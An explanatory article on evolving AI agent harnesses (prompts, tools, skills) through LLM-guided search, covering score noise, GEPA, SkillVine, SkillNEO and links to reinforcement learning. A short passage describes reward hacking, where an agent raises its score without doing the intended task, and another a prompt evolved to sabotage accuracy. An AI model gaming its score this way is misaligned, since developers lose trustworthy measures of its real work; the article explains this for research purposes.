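# Evolving the components of AI agents, and the risks of selecting on a noisy score

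## What is an evolved agent, and what is it scored on?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps by consulting a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. At each step, the model receives the history of the task so far as text and writes a reply. The program turns that reply into an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and feeds the result back to the model. Developers can improve an agent by retraining the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. They can also leave the weights alone and change the program around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. Engineers have mostly done this by hand, reading records of failed runs and adjusting whatever seemed to have gone wrong. Researchers now hand much of this work to evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes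 changes and the search scores each one on a set of test tasks, keeping those that score well. An evolved agent is one whose surrounding program was produced by such a search.

### The model and its harness

Everything around the model in an agent is usually called the harness. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (π, H), where π is the model and H is the harness. The search changes only H and leaves the model's weights frozen. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, but call the harness a "scaffold". They note that changes to the scaffold are typically faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights, while retraining costs more and has more lasting, general effects.

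A harness can be very small. The core of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, according to its *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. When a user gives it a bug to fix, the harness sends the model the bug report with some instructions, and the model answers with a command for bash, the standard text interface to a Linux computer. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the message history and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model submits a fix. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model, the agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability.

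Someone who wanted to improve mini-SWE-agent without touching the model could change any of the following:

- The prompt. A new line might tell the model to reproduce the bug before editing anything.
- The tools. The agent has only bash, and a developer could add a tool that shows long files a page at a time.
- The memory. The history simply grows, and a variant could summarise old output once it gets long.
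- The skills. A skill is a stored piece of procedure, in text or code, that the agent can load when a task calls for it, for example a page on how to run the test suite of one particular project.
- The control code. A variant could refuse to finish until the tests have run, or start a second attempt when they fail.

Each of these is a component of the harness, and a search may edit one or several at a time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The score therefore depends on both, and a harness that scores well with one model may not score well with another.

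### The loop

Most methods run the same basic loop, which Xia and colleagues describe in general form. Suppose a developer wants to evolve mini-SWE-agent and has collected 50 bugs, each with tests that pass only when the bug is fixed.

1. Choose a parent version. At the start there is only the original harness. Later the parent is usually the incumbent, the version that the search currently keeps, although some searches also store older versions and branch from those.
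2. Run the parent on the 50 bugs. Every run leaves a transcript of commands, outputs and reasoning, along with a pass or a fail. Say the parent fixes 25.
3. Read the results. A language model goes through the transcripts and summarises what went wrong. It might find that in eight of the failures the agent edited the right file but never ran the tests.
4. Propose a change. A language model in the role of proposer writes one or more candidates, new versions of a component or of the whole harness. One candidate might add a check that blocks the agent from finishing before the tests have run.
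5. Score each candidate by running it on the same 50 bugs.
6. Keep or discard. If the best candidate scores higher than the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the old one stays, and the loop starts again.

Xia and colleagues compress the last step into one line:

H(t+1) = the harness with the highest Ŝ among H(t) and its candidates

Here t counts the rounds and Ŝ is the measured score, averaged over all the tasks and over k runs of each task. The hat marks an estimate from a finite number of runs. The true score, S, is the average the harness would reach over unlimited tasks and runs. In the paper's experiments, one model, Claude Opus 4.8, both ran inside the agent and wrote the proposals, so it was in effect rewriting the harness it ran in.

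Evolutionary terms fit this loop fairly well. The edits are the variation, a candidate inherits everything in its parent that the proposer did not change, and step 6 is selection.

Evolved agents differ from organisms in where their mutations come from. Mutations in nature arise without regard to what the organism needs, and classical genetic algorithms imitate this by flipping bits or swapping pieces of code at random. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes such mutations as uninformed. A proposer model is given the parent's score, and often the task description and recent failures too, so its mutations are directed toward a goal. They also take more compute, so searches that use language models often work with dozens or the low hundreds of candidates, whereas classical algorithms could run millions of quick evaluations.

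A toy model in the same paper shows how much aim can matter. Each candidate is a single number, its quality, and a mutation multiplies the parent's quality by a factor μ and adds a random amount. If μ is below 1, children tend to slip back toward the average, and the best quality after n proposals grows only like the square root of log n, so going from 100 proposals to 10,000 raises the best result by about 41%. If μ equals 1, children keep what their parents had, and the best quality grows in proportion to n. If μ is above 1, it grows exponentially. The toy search has one advantage over a real search over harnesses, which is that it reads each candidate's quality exactly instead of relying on Ŝ.

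Aimed mutations may also be less varied than random ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, with no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A classical random mutation operator showed no comparable convergence. The programs were controllers for a grid world and the models saw no scores or failures, so the figures probably don't carry over directly to harness search. They do suggest that a proposer given no new information keeps returning to a few program structures.

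### The fitness signal and the two sets of tasks

The fitness signal is the score the search uses to decide what to keep. For a coding agent, it is usually the share of tasks on which the tests pass. For work that no test can check, such as drafting a legal memo, a second language model often grades the result against written criteria.

The selection set is the set of tasks on which the search scores its candidates. The developer keeps a held-out set of tasks, which the search never uses, to measure real improvement. Xia and colleagues, for instance, split a benchmark of legal work into 120 tasks for the search and 40 held-out tasks. For coding, they evolved the harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a harder check because its tasks are of a different kind.

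The separation is necessary because the search reuses the same tasks, and each round's proposals depend on what earlier rounds revealed about them. Scores will rise, but some of the gain will come from knowledge specific to those tasks. A held-out set guards against this only as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions.

Selection sets also tend to be small, since every candidate has to run on every task. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when evaluating a new agent, reasoning that early changes have large effects that a small sample can detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger sets to detect smaller effects. The same applies to an automatic search that has been running for a while.

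### Where the noise comes from

Run the same harness twice and the score will usually differ. This random error is noise, and it enters at several points.

One source of noise is the choice of tasks. The developer's 50 bugs are a sample of all the bugs the agent might meet, and another 50, equally well chosen, would have been a little easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. Rerunning the agent on the same 50 bugs doesn't reduce or reveal it.

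Another source of noise is the model's sampling, which Wang calls prediction noise. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same bug can therefore take different paths, and one may fix it while the other fails.

The environment also adds errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that in one setup as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agent works. Most of those faults were unrelated to the model's ability. The company's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure this formally.

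Some of the environment's effect on a score is systematic. In the same experiments, with model, harness and tasks unchanged, lifting the limits on memory and processing power raised the success rate by 6 points, partly because the agent could now install large software packages that had previously crashed the container. If a search scored the incumbent under tight limits and a candidate under loose ones, the candidate's score would include points that came from the extra memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's calibration method for version 4.0 and report fewer timeouts and errors as a result.

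Finally, a judge model can grade the same work differently on different occasions, especially when its criteria are vague. How much this matters depends on the benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026), which combines formal checks with a judge's scores, ran one coding setup five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent passed the formal checks. Of the 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

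### How large the noise is

For tasks that end in a pass or a fail, a standard formula gives the typical size of the error. If the true success rate is p and the agent attempts n tasks once each, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, with 50 tasks, and about 3.5 points with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. About two in three measurements fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 19 in 20 fall within two. An agent that truly solves half of all bugs will therefore score between 36% and 64% on a set of 50 about 19 times in 20.

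The formula combines the noise from task choice and model sampling without separating them. If an agent has an even chance of fixing each bug, all of its noise comes from sampling, and repeated runs will show it. An agent that always fixes half the world's bugs and never fixes the rest will get the same score every time on a given set of tasks. With 50 tasks, that score will still typically be about 7 points away from the agent's general ability.

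A search compares two versions, and each score has its own error. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single score, or 10 points with 50 tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this error, because a hard bug tends to be hard for both. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this pairing usually brings the error of the difference back to about that of a single score. Averaging repeated runs reduces it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points with neither technique to between 2 and 4 with both. In the example of mini-SWE-agent, a candidate that fixes 28 of the 50 bugs against the parent's 25 is ahead by 6 points, which is within the noise. Choosing the top scorer from many candidates makes the problem worse, because the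 highest score is biased upward (the winner's curse).

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of run-to-run variation in coding agents. It covers three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's sampling is). Each of the twelve combinations was tested ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

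Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes the model pick the most likely token every time, did not remove the variation. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still produce small differences, and these grow. In one case, two runs on a bug in Django, a web framework, were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

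These figures understate the problem for a typical search. The 1.5 points come from 500 tasks, and on 50 similar tasks the same randomness would produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The figures also leave out variation from the choice of tasks, since every run used the same 500. For one combination with a mean score of 34.4%, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5, which implies that reruns capture only about half of the variance. Even without the variance from task choice, they calculate that detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point about 36, which is more than most searches can run for every candidate.

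Totals can also hide how much results on single tasks vary between runs, because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancel out. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same model twice on 980 web-development tasks, at temperature 0 and with identical conditions for the first attempt. Between the two runs, 11.5% of the tasks flipped from pass to fail or from fail to pass. With a second model the share was 12.7%, and on one project the success rate fell from 60% to 25% with no change to the agent. This variation affects proposals as well as scores, because a proposer that reads the failures from a single run will sometimes try to fix a failure that was due to chance.

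Repeating a test does not help when the grader rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though its solution served the customer better than the expected answer. Averaging over more tasks and runs reduces noise, which is random error in a score, but not the proxy gap, which is the systematic difference between what the score rewards and what the developer wanted. That gap makes reward hacking possible, where an agent raises its score without doing the intended task.

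## How are prompts, tools and skills evolved?

Early searches applied this loop to prompts alone. Prompts are the easiest component to evolve because a language model can rewrite them directly without changing the rest of the harness. Newer methods also evolve skills, which may contain scripts as well as text, and tools, which other components call. The methods differ in how much information the proposer gets about past failures and in which versions can become parents.

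### Early prompt evolution

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to perform crossover and mutation, the two steps that produce variants in a classical genetic algorithm. Crossover combines two parents into one child. Classical operators change the elements of a sequence independently, which would garble most prompts, but a language model can merge two instructions into one that still makes sense.

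EvoPrompt starts from a population of N prompts, some by people and some by a model, and scores each one on a selection set. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw two parents at random, with chances proportional to their scores. A prompt that scores 80 is twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 40.
2. Ask the model to cross the two parents and then mutate the result.
3. Score the child, and repeat until there are N children.
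4. Pool the N children with the N existing prompts and keep the N best.

Guo and colleagues also tried a version based on differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers that adds the difference between two solutions to a third. In the prompt version, the model finds the parts where two prompts differ and rewrites only those, on the reasoning that whatever two surviving prompts have in common probably helps. It works the rewritten parts into the best prompt so far, then crosses the result with an existing prompt. The child replaces that existing prompt if it scores higher.

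Differential evolution raised average accuracy on seven text-classification datasets from about 70% with human-written prompts to 77%. GPT-3.5 proposed the new prompts, and Alpaca-7b, a small open model, ran both sets. Two datasets accounted for three quarters of the gain in average accuracy. On one, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is subjective, accuracy rose from 50% to 76%. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, where the human prompt already reached 94%, it rose by only 1 point.

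In EvoPrompt, people wrote the instructions for crossover and mutation, and these stayed fixed. *Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves them as well. Its mutation prompts tell the model how to rewrite a task prompt, and the model also rewrites the mutation prompts, so the search can discover better ways of producing variants. It does not invent new ways of evaluating those variants, so a search like this can get better at raising its score without the score becoming a better measure of what the developer wanted.

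### GEPA

EvoPrompt's proposer receives the parent prompts but no record of what went wrong when they ran. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the search in *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto) around that record, and they present the method mainly as an alternative to reinforcement learning. It works on systems made up of several language model calls, or modules, each with its own prompt. In a question-answering system, for example, one module might summarise the first documents found and another might write the next search query.

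The developer splits the training tasks into a feedback set, which supplies the lessons, and a validation set, which serves as the selection set. GEPA scores the original system on the validation set and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool of versions found so far.
2. Choose one module to change, taking each in turn.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch, a small random sample of the feedback set. Record the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the score, and any text that the evaluator produced along the way.
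4. Give a language model the current prompt and these records. The model works out which parts of the prompt led to success or failure and writes a new version.
5. Run the changed system on the same minibatch, and discard it if the score has not improved.
6. If the score has improved, add the new version to the pool and run it on every task in the validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the validation set.

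The evaluator's text in step 3 can strongly affect the proposal. If a program fails to compile, it scores 0, and the proposer can't tell from the score alone what to fix, but the compiler's error message often identifies the faulty line. Developers can also add written comments from human graders.

Evolved prompts can be long and specific. For the module that writes the second search query, Agrawal and colleagues started with a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. The evolved prompt states that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and that the new query should target what is missing. In its example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. Much of this advice is general, but the proposer seems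 to have taken the Madeira example from a training task.

The minibatch in step 5 filters prompts using few runs (a run is one attempt at one task), and most of the runs come afterwards. Across six benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs. It needed only 79 to 737 runs on the feedback set to reach its best prompts. Most of the rest were used for validation, to find out which prompts were good.

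### Choosing the next parent

The obvious choice in step 1 is the prompt with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues plot a search that did this. It found one improvement, then used up its budget trying to refine that version further. GEPA instead considers which prompt does best on each validation task. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
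|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 65 |
| Prompt B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Prompt C | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 | 45 |

A greedy search would always rewrite A. A beam search, which keeps the prompts with the highest averages, would keep A and B if it kept two. GEPA keeps A, which leads on three tasks, and C, which leads on task 4 despite having the lowest average. B leads on no task, so it cannot become a parent. GEPA draws the parent at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each prompt leads, so A has a 75% chance and C has 25%. C is worth keeping because it probably contains an instruction for problems like task 4 that A lacks, and later rewrites can build on that instruction.

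The "Pareto" in the name refers to Pareto dominance, a standard idea in optimisation. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines one candidate as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. GEPA removes dominated prompts, which matters when several tie for first place. If a prompt D also scored 90 on task 4 but did worse than C on the other three, C would dominate it and GEPA would remove D. MOAE applies the same test to different objectives instead of different tasks. It keeps candidates that are strong on task success, on the quality of the agent's steps or on safety, and uses the developer's preference among the three only when the search picks a version to deploy.

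Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of GEPA fixed. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for greedy selection and 5.1 for beam search with a width of four. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, greedy selection ended 6 points below the original prompt. The comparison covers only one small model, but the differences are large. A possible weakness of Pareto selection is that one good result can keep a prompt in the pool, and some of those results will be lucky.

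### Searching combinations of instructions and examples

GEPA writes each new prompt in response to its parent's failures. MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser when GEPA appeared, is a later version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). MIPRO instead chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt, for each module. A language model proposes instructions after looking at the program and the data, and the optimiser then searches for a combination of instructions and demonstrations that works well across all modules.

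The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching a million for three modules that each have ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of demonstrations. MIPRO therefore scores some combinations on minibatches and fits a surrogate model, which statistically predicts how well untested combinations would do. It uses these predictions to choose what to try next. With the open model Llama-3-8B, MIPRO beat its baselines on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

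Agrawal and colleagues compared MIPROv2 with GEPA on six benchmarks, using held-out questions because validation scores can overstate accuracy. With GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the average score by 5.6 points and GEPA raised it by 12.2. With Qwen3 8B, the gains were 2.6 and 9.6 points. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter because they contained no demonstrations, which made every later call cost less. Earlier studies had often found that choosing good examples helped more than rewriting instructions. Agrawal and colleagues think this has changed mainly because newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own mistakes.

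### What a skill holds and where it comes from

Skills usually follow the format used in SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that come with skills for the agent to load. Each skill in the benchmark has a document named SKILL.md and may also include scripts and other resources, according to *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026). For example, a skill for building spreadsheet reports might include a description of when to use it, the steps in order, and a script that checks the finished file.

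A skill in this format can fail in two ways. The agent may never open it, in which case the proposer should rewrite the description. Or the agent may open it and still get the task wrong, which suggests a problem with the steps or the scripts. Ma and colleagues give their proposer a record of which skills the agent consulted so it can tell these cases apart.

Most methods extract skills from trajectories, the records of an agent's past runs. In *SkillSmith* (2026), a cloud agent prepares a skill for a local agent that runs on the user's machine. The cloud agent attempts each training task, receives feedback from an evaluator and writes a report on what it learned. The system groups similar reports, draws a lesson from each group and merges the lessons into a first version of the skill. The local agent then tries the tasks with that skill, and its failures become new reports. The cloud agent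 groups these reports, traces the failures to particular parts of the skill and edits those parts. Grouping probably gives some protection against noise, since a chance failure is less likely to appear in several reports.

The evaluator can be a language model. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) uses a separate model session to write tests from the task's instructions, its visible inputs and the files the agent produced. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds both the skill and its tests from documentation, code repositories and web pages, without access to the benchmark's own tests. Its tests rely on facts that anyone can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. If the agent fails because it lacks some knowledge, the system searches for that knowledge before revising the skill.

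On SkillsBench, OpenSkill raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5% without skills to 43.6%, close to the 44.5% the model reached with human-written skills. But automatic skills can also do harm. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 25.0% without skills to 11.2% with those from AutoSkill, an earlier method that refines skills from past interactions.

Once a library exists, the search has to maintain it. In SkillNEO, an editor model can rewrite, add, remove or reorganise a skill's files, or copy in a procedure from another version. In a sales data task, one version handled state names correctly but often failed to set up the pivot tables, while a sibling version had a sound method for building them. The proposer identified this from the run records and had the editor copy the first version's extraction procedure into the sibling.

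Pruning matters because a larger library can make an agent worse. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Song and Wei in which expanding a small library to 202 skills lowered performance by up to 21%. Up to 68% of that loss came from "skill shadowing", in which the agent picks the wrong skill more often as the library grows.

### One path or many branches

The usual way to evolve a skill library is to run the basic loop on a single copy. The search applies the edits from each batch of tasks to the latest version and keeps the result if the validation score rises. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule may help on one batch but hurt performance on later ones, when the search can no longer return to the version without it.

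The SkillVine system stores every version in an archive, from which new candidates can branch. It updates one path, called the trunk, on every batch in the usual way. At each step, it also updates two branches on the same batch. A branch continues from its latest version if its previous update succeeded, and otherwise restarts from another version in the archive.

One of the two branches looks for versions that complement the trunk. It rates each stored version by its validation accuracy, with a bonus for having few children so far and a term for complementarity:

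C = (share of the trunk's failures that this version solves) − 1.6 × (share of the trunk's successes that it fails)

Suppose the trunk solves 60 of 100 validation tasks. A version that solves 10 of the other 40 but fails 6 of the trunk's 60 scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it failed 12 of the 60, it would score −0.07. Like GEPA's selection rule, this score credits a version for the particular tasks it solves. The other branch uses only validation accuracy.

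SkillVine also uses the trunk to judge each batch. If the trunk's update succeeds, the branches apply all their edits at once, which takes only one evaluation. If it fails, the batch may have produced some bad edits, so the branches test theirs one at a time and keep only those that raise the score.

Liu and colleagues tested two models on five benchmarks that cover spreadsheets, mathematics and questions about documents, search results and tables. They compared SkillVine with six alternatives, including plain linear updating and Hermes-SE, a system based on GEPA. SkillVine had the highest test score in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. With DeepSeek-V4-flash on SpreadsheetBench, SkillVine scored 71.5% and linear updating scored 48.0%.

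That 23-point gap is the largest in the study, and it overstates the benefit of branching. SkillOpt-Lite, which also follows a single path and supplied the code that SkillVine builds on, scored 66.2% on the same benchmark. SkillVine led the best alternative by more than 3 points in only one combination, and on SearchQA it led by less than half a point with both models. The best of six alternatives is a demanding standard, because some of the six will have scored well by luck.

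The comparison with random branching is more informative. SkillVine beat it in all ten combinations, so the gains do not come only from having more branches. On SpreadsheetBench with DeepSeek, choosing parents at random, with nothing else in the method changed, lowered the score from 71.5% to 67.3%, even though the random version used slightly more runs. Liu and colleagues also report that all ten final libraries came from branches. This is weaker evidence, because branches produced most of the candidates and would often produce the winner even if their candidates were no better on average.

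### Keeping a version that scores lower

SkillVine can branch from an old version, but it still accepts an update only if the result beats its parent. Ma and colleagues think this rule is too strict for skills. A repair may need several edits that depend on each other, such as a new script and an instruction for the agent to run it, and the score may stay flat or even fall until the last edit is in place.

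SkillNEO therefore chooses which version to use separately from which versions to keep working on. In each generation, it creates six children and runs each one once. It runs the best three twice more, and these normally become the next parents, even if they all score below their own parents. This kind of selection is called non-elitist because the best versions so far aren't guaranteed a place among the parents. The version in use, called the incumbent, is replaced only when a child beats it on the average of three runs, and SkillNEO reruns the incumbent for each comparison. The search can also go back to an older version and revise it using information from later runs.

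A task on detecting gravitational waves shows how this can help. One version scored zero in all three runs, although it passed eight of the nine checks each time. It failed the ninth because the agent searched from 15 hertz, a setting meant for preparing the data, when another skill specified 20. SkillNEO kept this version as a parent even though it had stored three higher-scoring ones. The child version put the two settings together in one skill and passed every check in all three runs.

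Ma and colleagues ran SkillNEO on 86 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-5.4 Mini to do the tasks, make the proposals and edit the skills. The model's average score rose from 49.1% with the original skills to 66.4%. The search changed the skills for 41 tasks, and the average on these rose from 31.5% to 67.8%. Scores improved on 29 of the 41 tasks and fell on none. For 16 of the 29, the final skill descended from a version that scored below the incumbent at the time. An elitist search might have reached equally good skills by another route, so these counts do not show how much of the gain depends on non-elitist selection.

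SkillNEO's gains measure something different from SkillVine's test scores, because SkillNEO evolves a separate set of skills for each task and then tests them on the same task with the same inputs. The final scores for the changed skills come from fresh runs, which removes the benefit of lucky runs during the search, but a skill may still contain details that help only with that task.

### Evolving tools together with skills

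During SkillNEO's searches, the changed skills shifted from text towards code. Their instructions became 35 lines shorter per task on average, while their scripts grew by 74 lines. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of shift an explicit part of the search. It evolves tools and skills together, and is a different system from the SkillSmith that prepares skills for a local agent.

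The same logic can often go in either a skill or a tool. A skill's instructions take up space in the context window, the limited text the model can read at once, and the model has to interpret them correctly every time. Only a tool's description takes up that space, and its code does the same thing on each call. Wei and colleagues therefore move logic into a tool when several skills need it, when unit tests can check it and when it requires no judgement about the particular task. Decisions about what to do and in what order stay in the skills.

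The system can change a tool in four ways:

- Patch fixes the code and leaves the interface alone.
- Retype changes the interface, meaning the inputs a tool takes or the output it returns, and updates every skill and tool that calls it.
- Extract turns logic that several skills share into a new tool.
- Inline does the reverse, putting a tool's logic back into the skills when they no longer share it.

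Whether extraction saves space depends on how many skills share the logic. If k skills each contain the same ℓ tokens of logic, a call to the new tool takes d tokens, and the tool's description takes m tokens, then extraction saves ℓ − d − m/k tokens per skill. For example, if three skills each contain the same 300 tokens of logic, the call takes 20 tokens and the description takes 90, extraction saves 250 tokens per skill.

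Wei and colleagues illustrate the approach with an invented example. A tool reads cells from a table by row and column number, but it is off by one column when the table has merged headers. If the search could only edit skills, every skill that used the tool would need its own correction. Their system instead patches the tool, changes its interface to take header names, and updates all the skills that use it. The search accepts or rejects these changes together, because changing the interface without updating the skills would break the agent.

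SkillSmith was compared with EvoSkill, a method that evolves only skills. On OfficeQA, which asks for calculations from tables in long documents, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 52.7% without evolution, 63.9% with EvoSkill and 72.2% with SkillSmith, averaged over five runs. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, 16.1% and 17.6% respectively. Each model wrote its own edits, so the larger models may have gained more because they proposed better changes, followed them better, or both.

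Removing parts of the system shows more clearly what tool evolution adds. On WildClawBench, a set of long tasks with many tools, the full system scored 41.4% with the 122-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6% when its tools could not be changed. When the proposer could edit tools freely, without the four defined operations, the score was 37.8% and the rate of tool errors rose from 3.2% to 14.7%. Even unrestricted editing helped, but much of the benefit depended on keeping tools and their callers consistent.

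### Why useful edits can harm each other

A search that scores each edit separately assumes that the gains add up. Wei and colleagues use a simple model of when they don't. For two skills that are both active, it reduces to

value = u₁ + u₂ + β

where u₁ and u₂ are what each skill contributes alone and β is their interaction. If each adds 4 points alone and β is −10, the two together lower the score by 2 points, although either would have passed a test by itself. When β is positive, the skills are worth more together than apart.

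Suppose a developer makes two changes to mini-SWE-agent. One summarises old output to save space, and the other tells the model to compare each new test failure with the exact wording of the previous one. Each change is reasonable on its own, but the summary may remove the wording the model needs to compare. Skills can also interfere with each other by competing for space in the context window, or by having descriptions so similar that the agent opens the wrong one.

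Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse on competition maths problems from 2022 to 2024, rewarding prompts that lowered the score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On 30 problems from the 2025 competition, it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The original prompt had almost the same formatting instruction and didn't cause this problem, so the drop seems to have come from combining the instruction with the trivia.

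Interactions also make it risky to merge good versions. GEPA's optional crossover step takes two lines of descent that improved different modules and combines the best version of each module. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the gain from 9.6 to 7.2, and the score on IFBench dropped from 38.6% to 28.2%, well below the unoptimised prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the search merged too early with Qwen3 8B, before the two lines had become different enough.

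Testing edits one at a time, as SkillVine does after a failed batch, catches edits that conflict with those already accepted. But it also discards edits that help only in combination with a later one, the kind of partial repair SkillNEO tries to keep. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since even a library of 14 skills has 91 pairs, and each comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from noise.

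Wei and colleagues estimate the interactions between skills from runs that the search needs anyway. During training, their system hides some of the retrieved skills at random and fits a statistical model to the results to estimate the effect of each skill and each pair. The system assumes that two skills don't interact until there is evidence that they do, and it retires skills that probably add nothing when used with the others. Without this part of the system, the library grew to 21 skills instead of 14, and accuracy on SealQA, a test of answering questions from conflicting search results, fell from 33.7% to 26.6%. Many pairs of skills seldom appear in the same run, so the estimates for those pairs are based on little data.

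## How does evolutionary search relate to reinforcement learning?

The searches described so far improve an agent by editing the text and code around its model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Both methods try variants, score them and favour the ones that score well, and in a simple case they follow the same equation. Researchers have compared the two directly, and some have combined them in a single training run.

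### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model can answer a task in many ways, each with some probability. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high score, or reward. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The process repeats on new tasks, often for tens of thousands of attempts.

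A score on its own doesn't show whether an attempt was good. Passing six tests out of ten might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second model to predict what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the second model and compares several attempts at the same task. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRL*, give its central formula. If the attempts in a group earn rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt i is

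Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. It also limits how much one update can change these probabilities and uses a penalty to keep the model close to a reference version. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group.

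### The replicator equation

Biologists describe selection by how the shares of different variants in a population change. Suppose a population contains several versions of a prompt. Let p(x) be the share of version x, f(x) its fitness, which here means its true success rate, and f̄ the average fitness of the population. Under selection, the shares follow the replicator equation:

dp(x)/dt = p(x) · (f(x) − f̄)

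A version's share grows when it does better than the population average and shrinks when it does worse. For a search that works in rounds, the equivalent rule multiplies each share by f(x)/f̄. Here is what happens to three prompts that start with equal shares:

| | Success rate | Share at start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
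| Prompt C | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Population average | | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.677 |

EvoPrompt applies this rule when it draws parents in proportion to their scores. A greedy search would move to prompt C immediately if the measured success rates were correct.

In reinforcement learning, a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, takes the place of the population. Here the policy picks one of the three prompts at random, with probabilities p(x), and its reward is 1 if the prompt succeeds. The population average becomes the policy's expected reward. Reinforcement learning increases this by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

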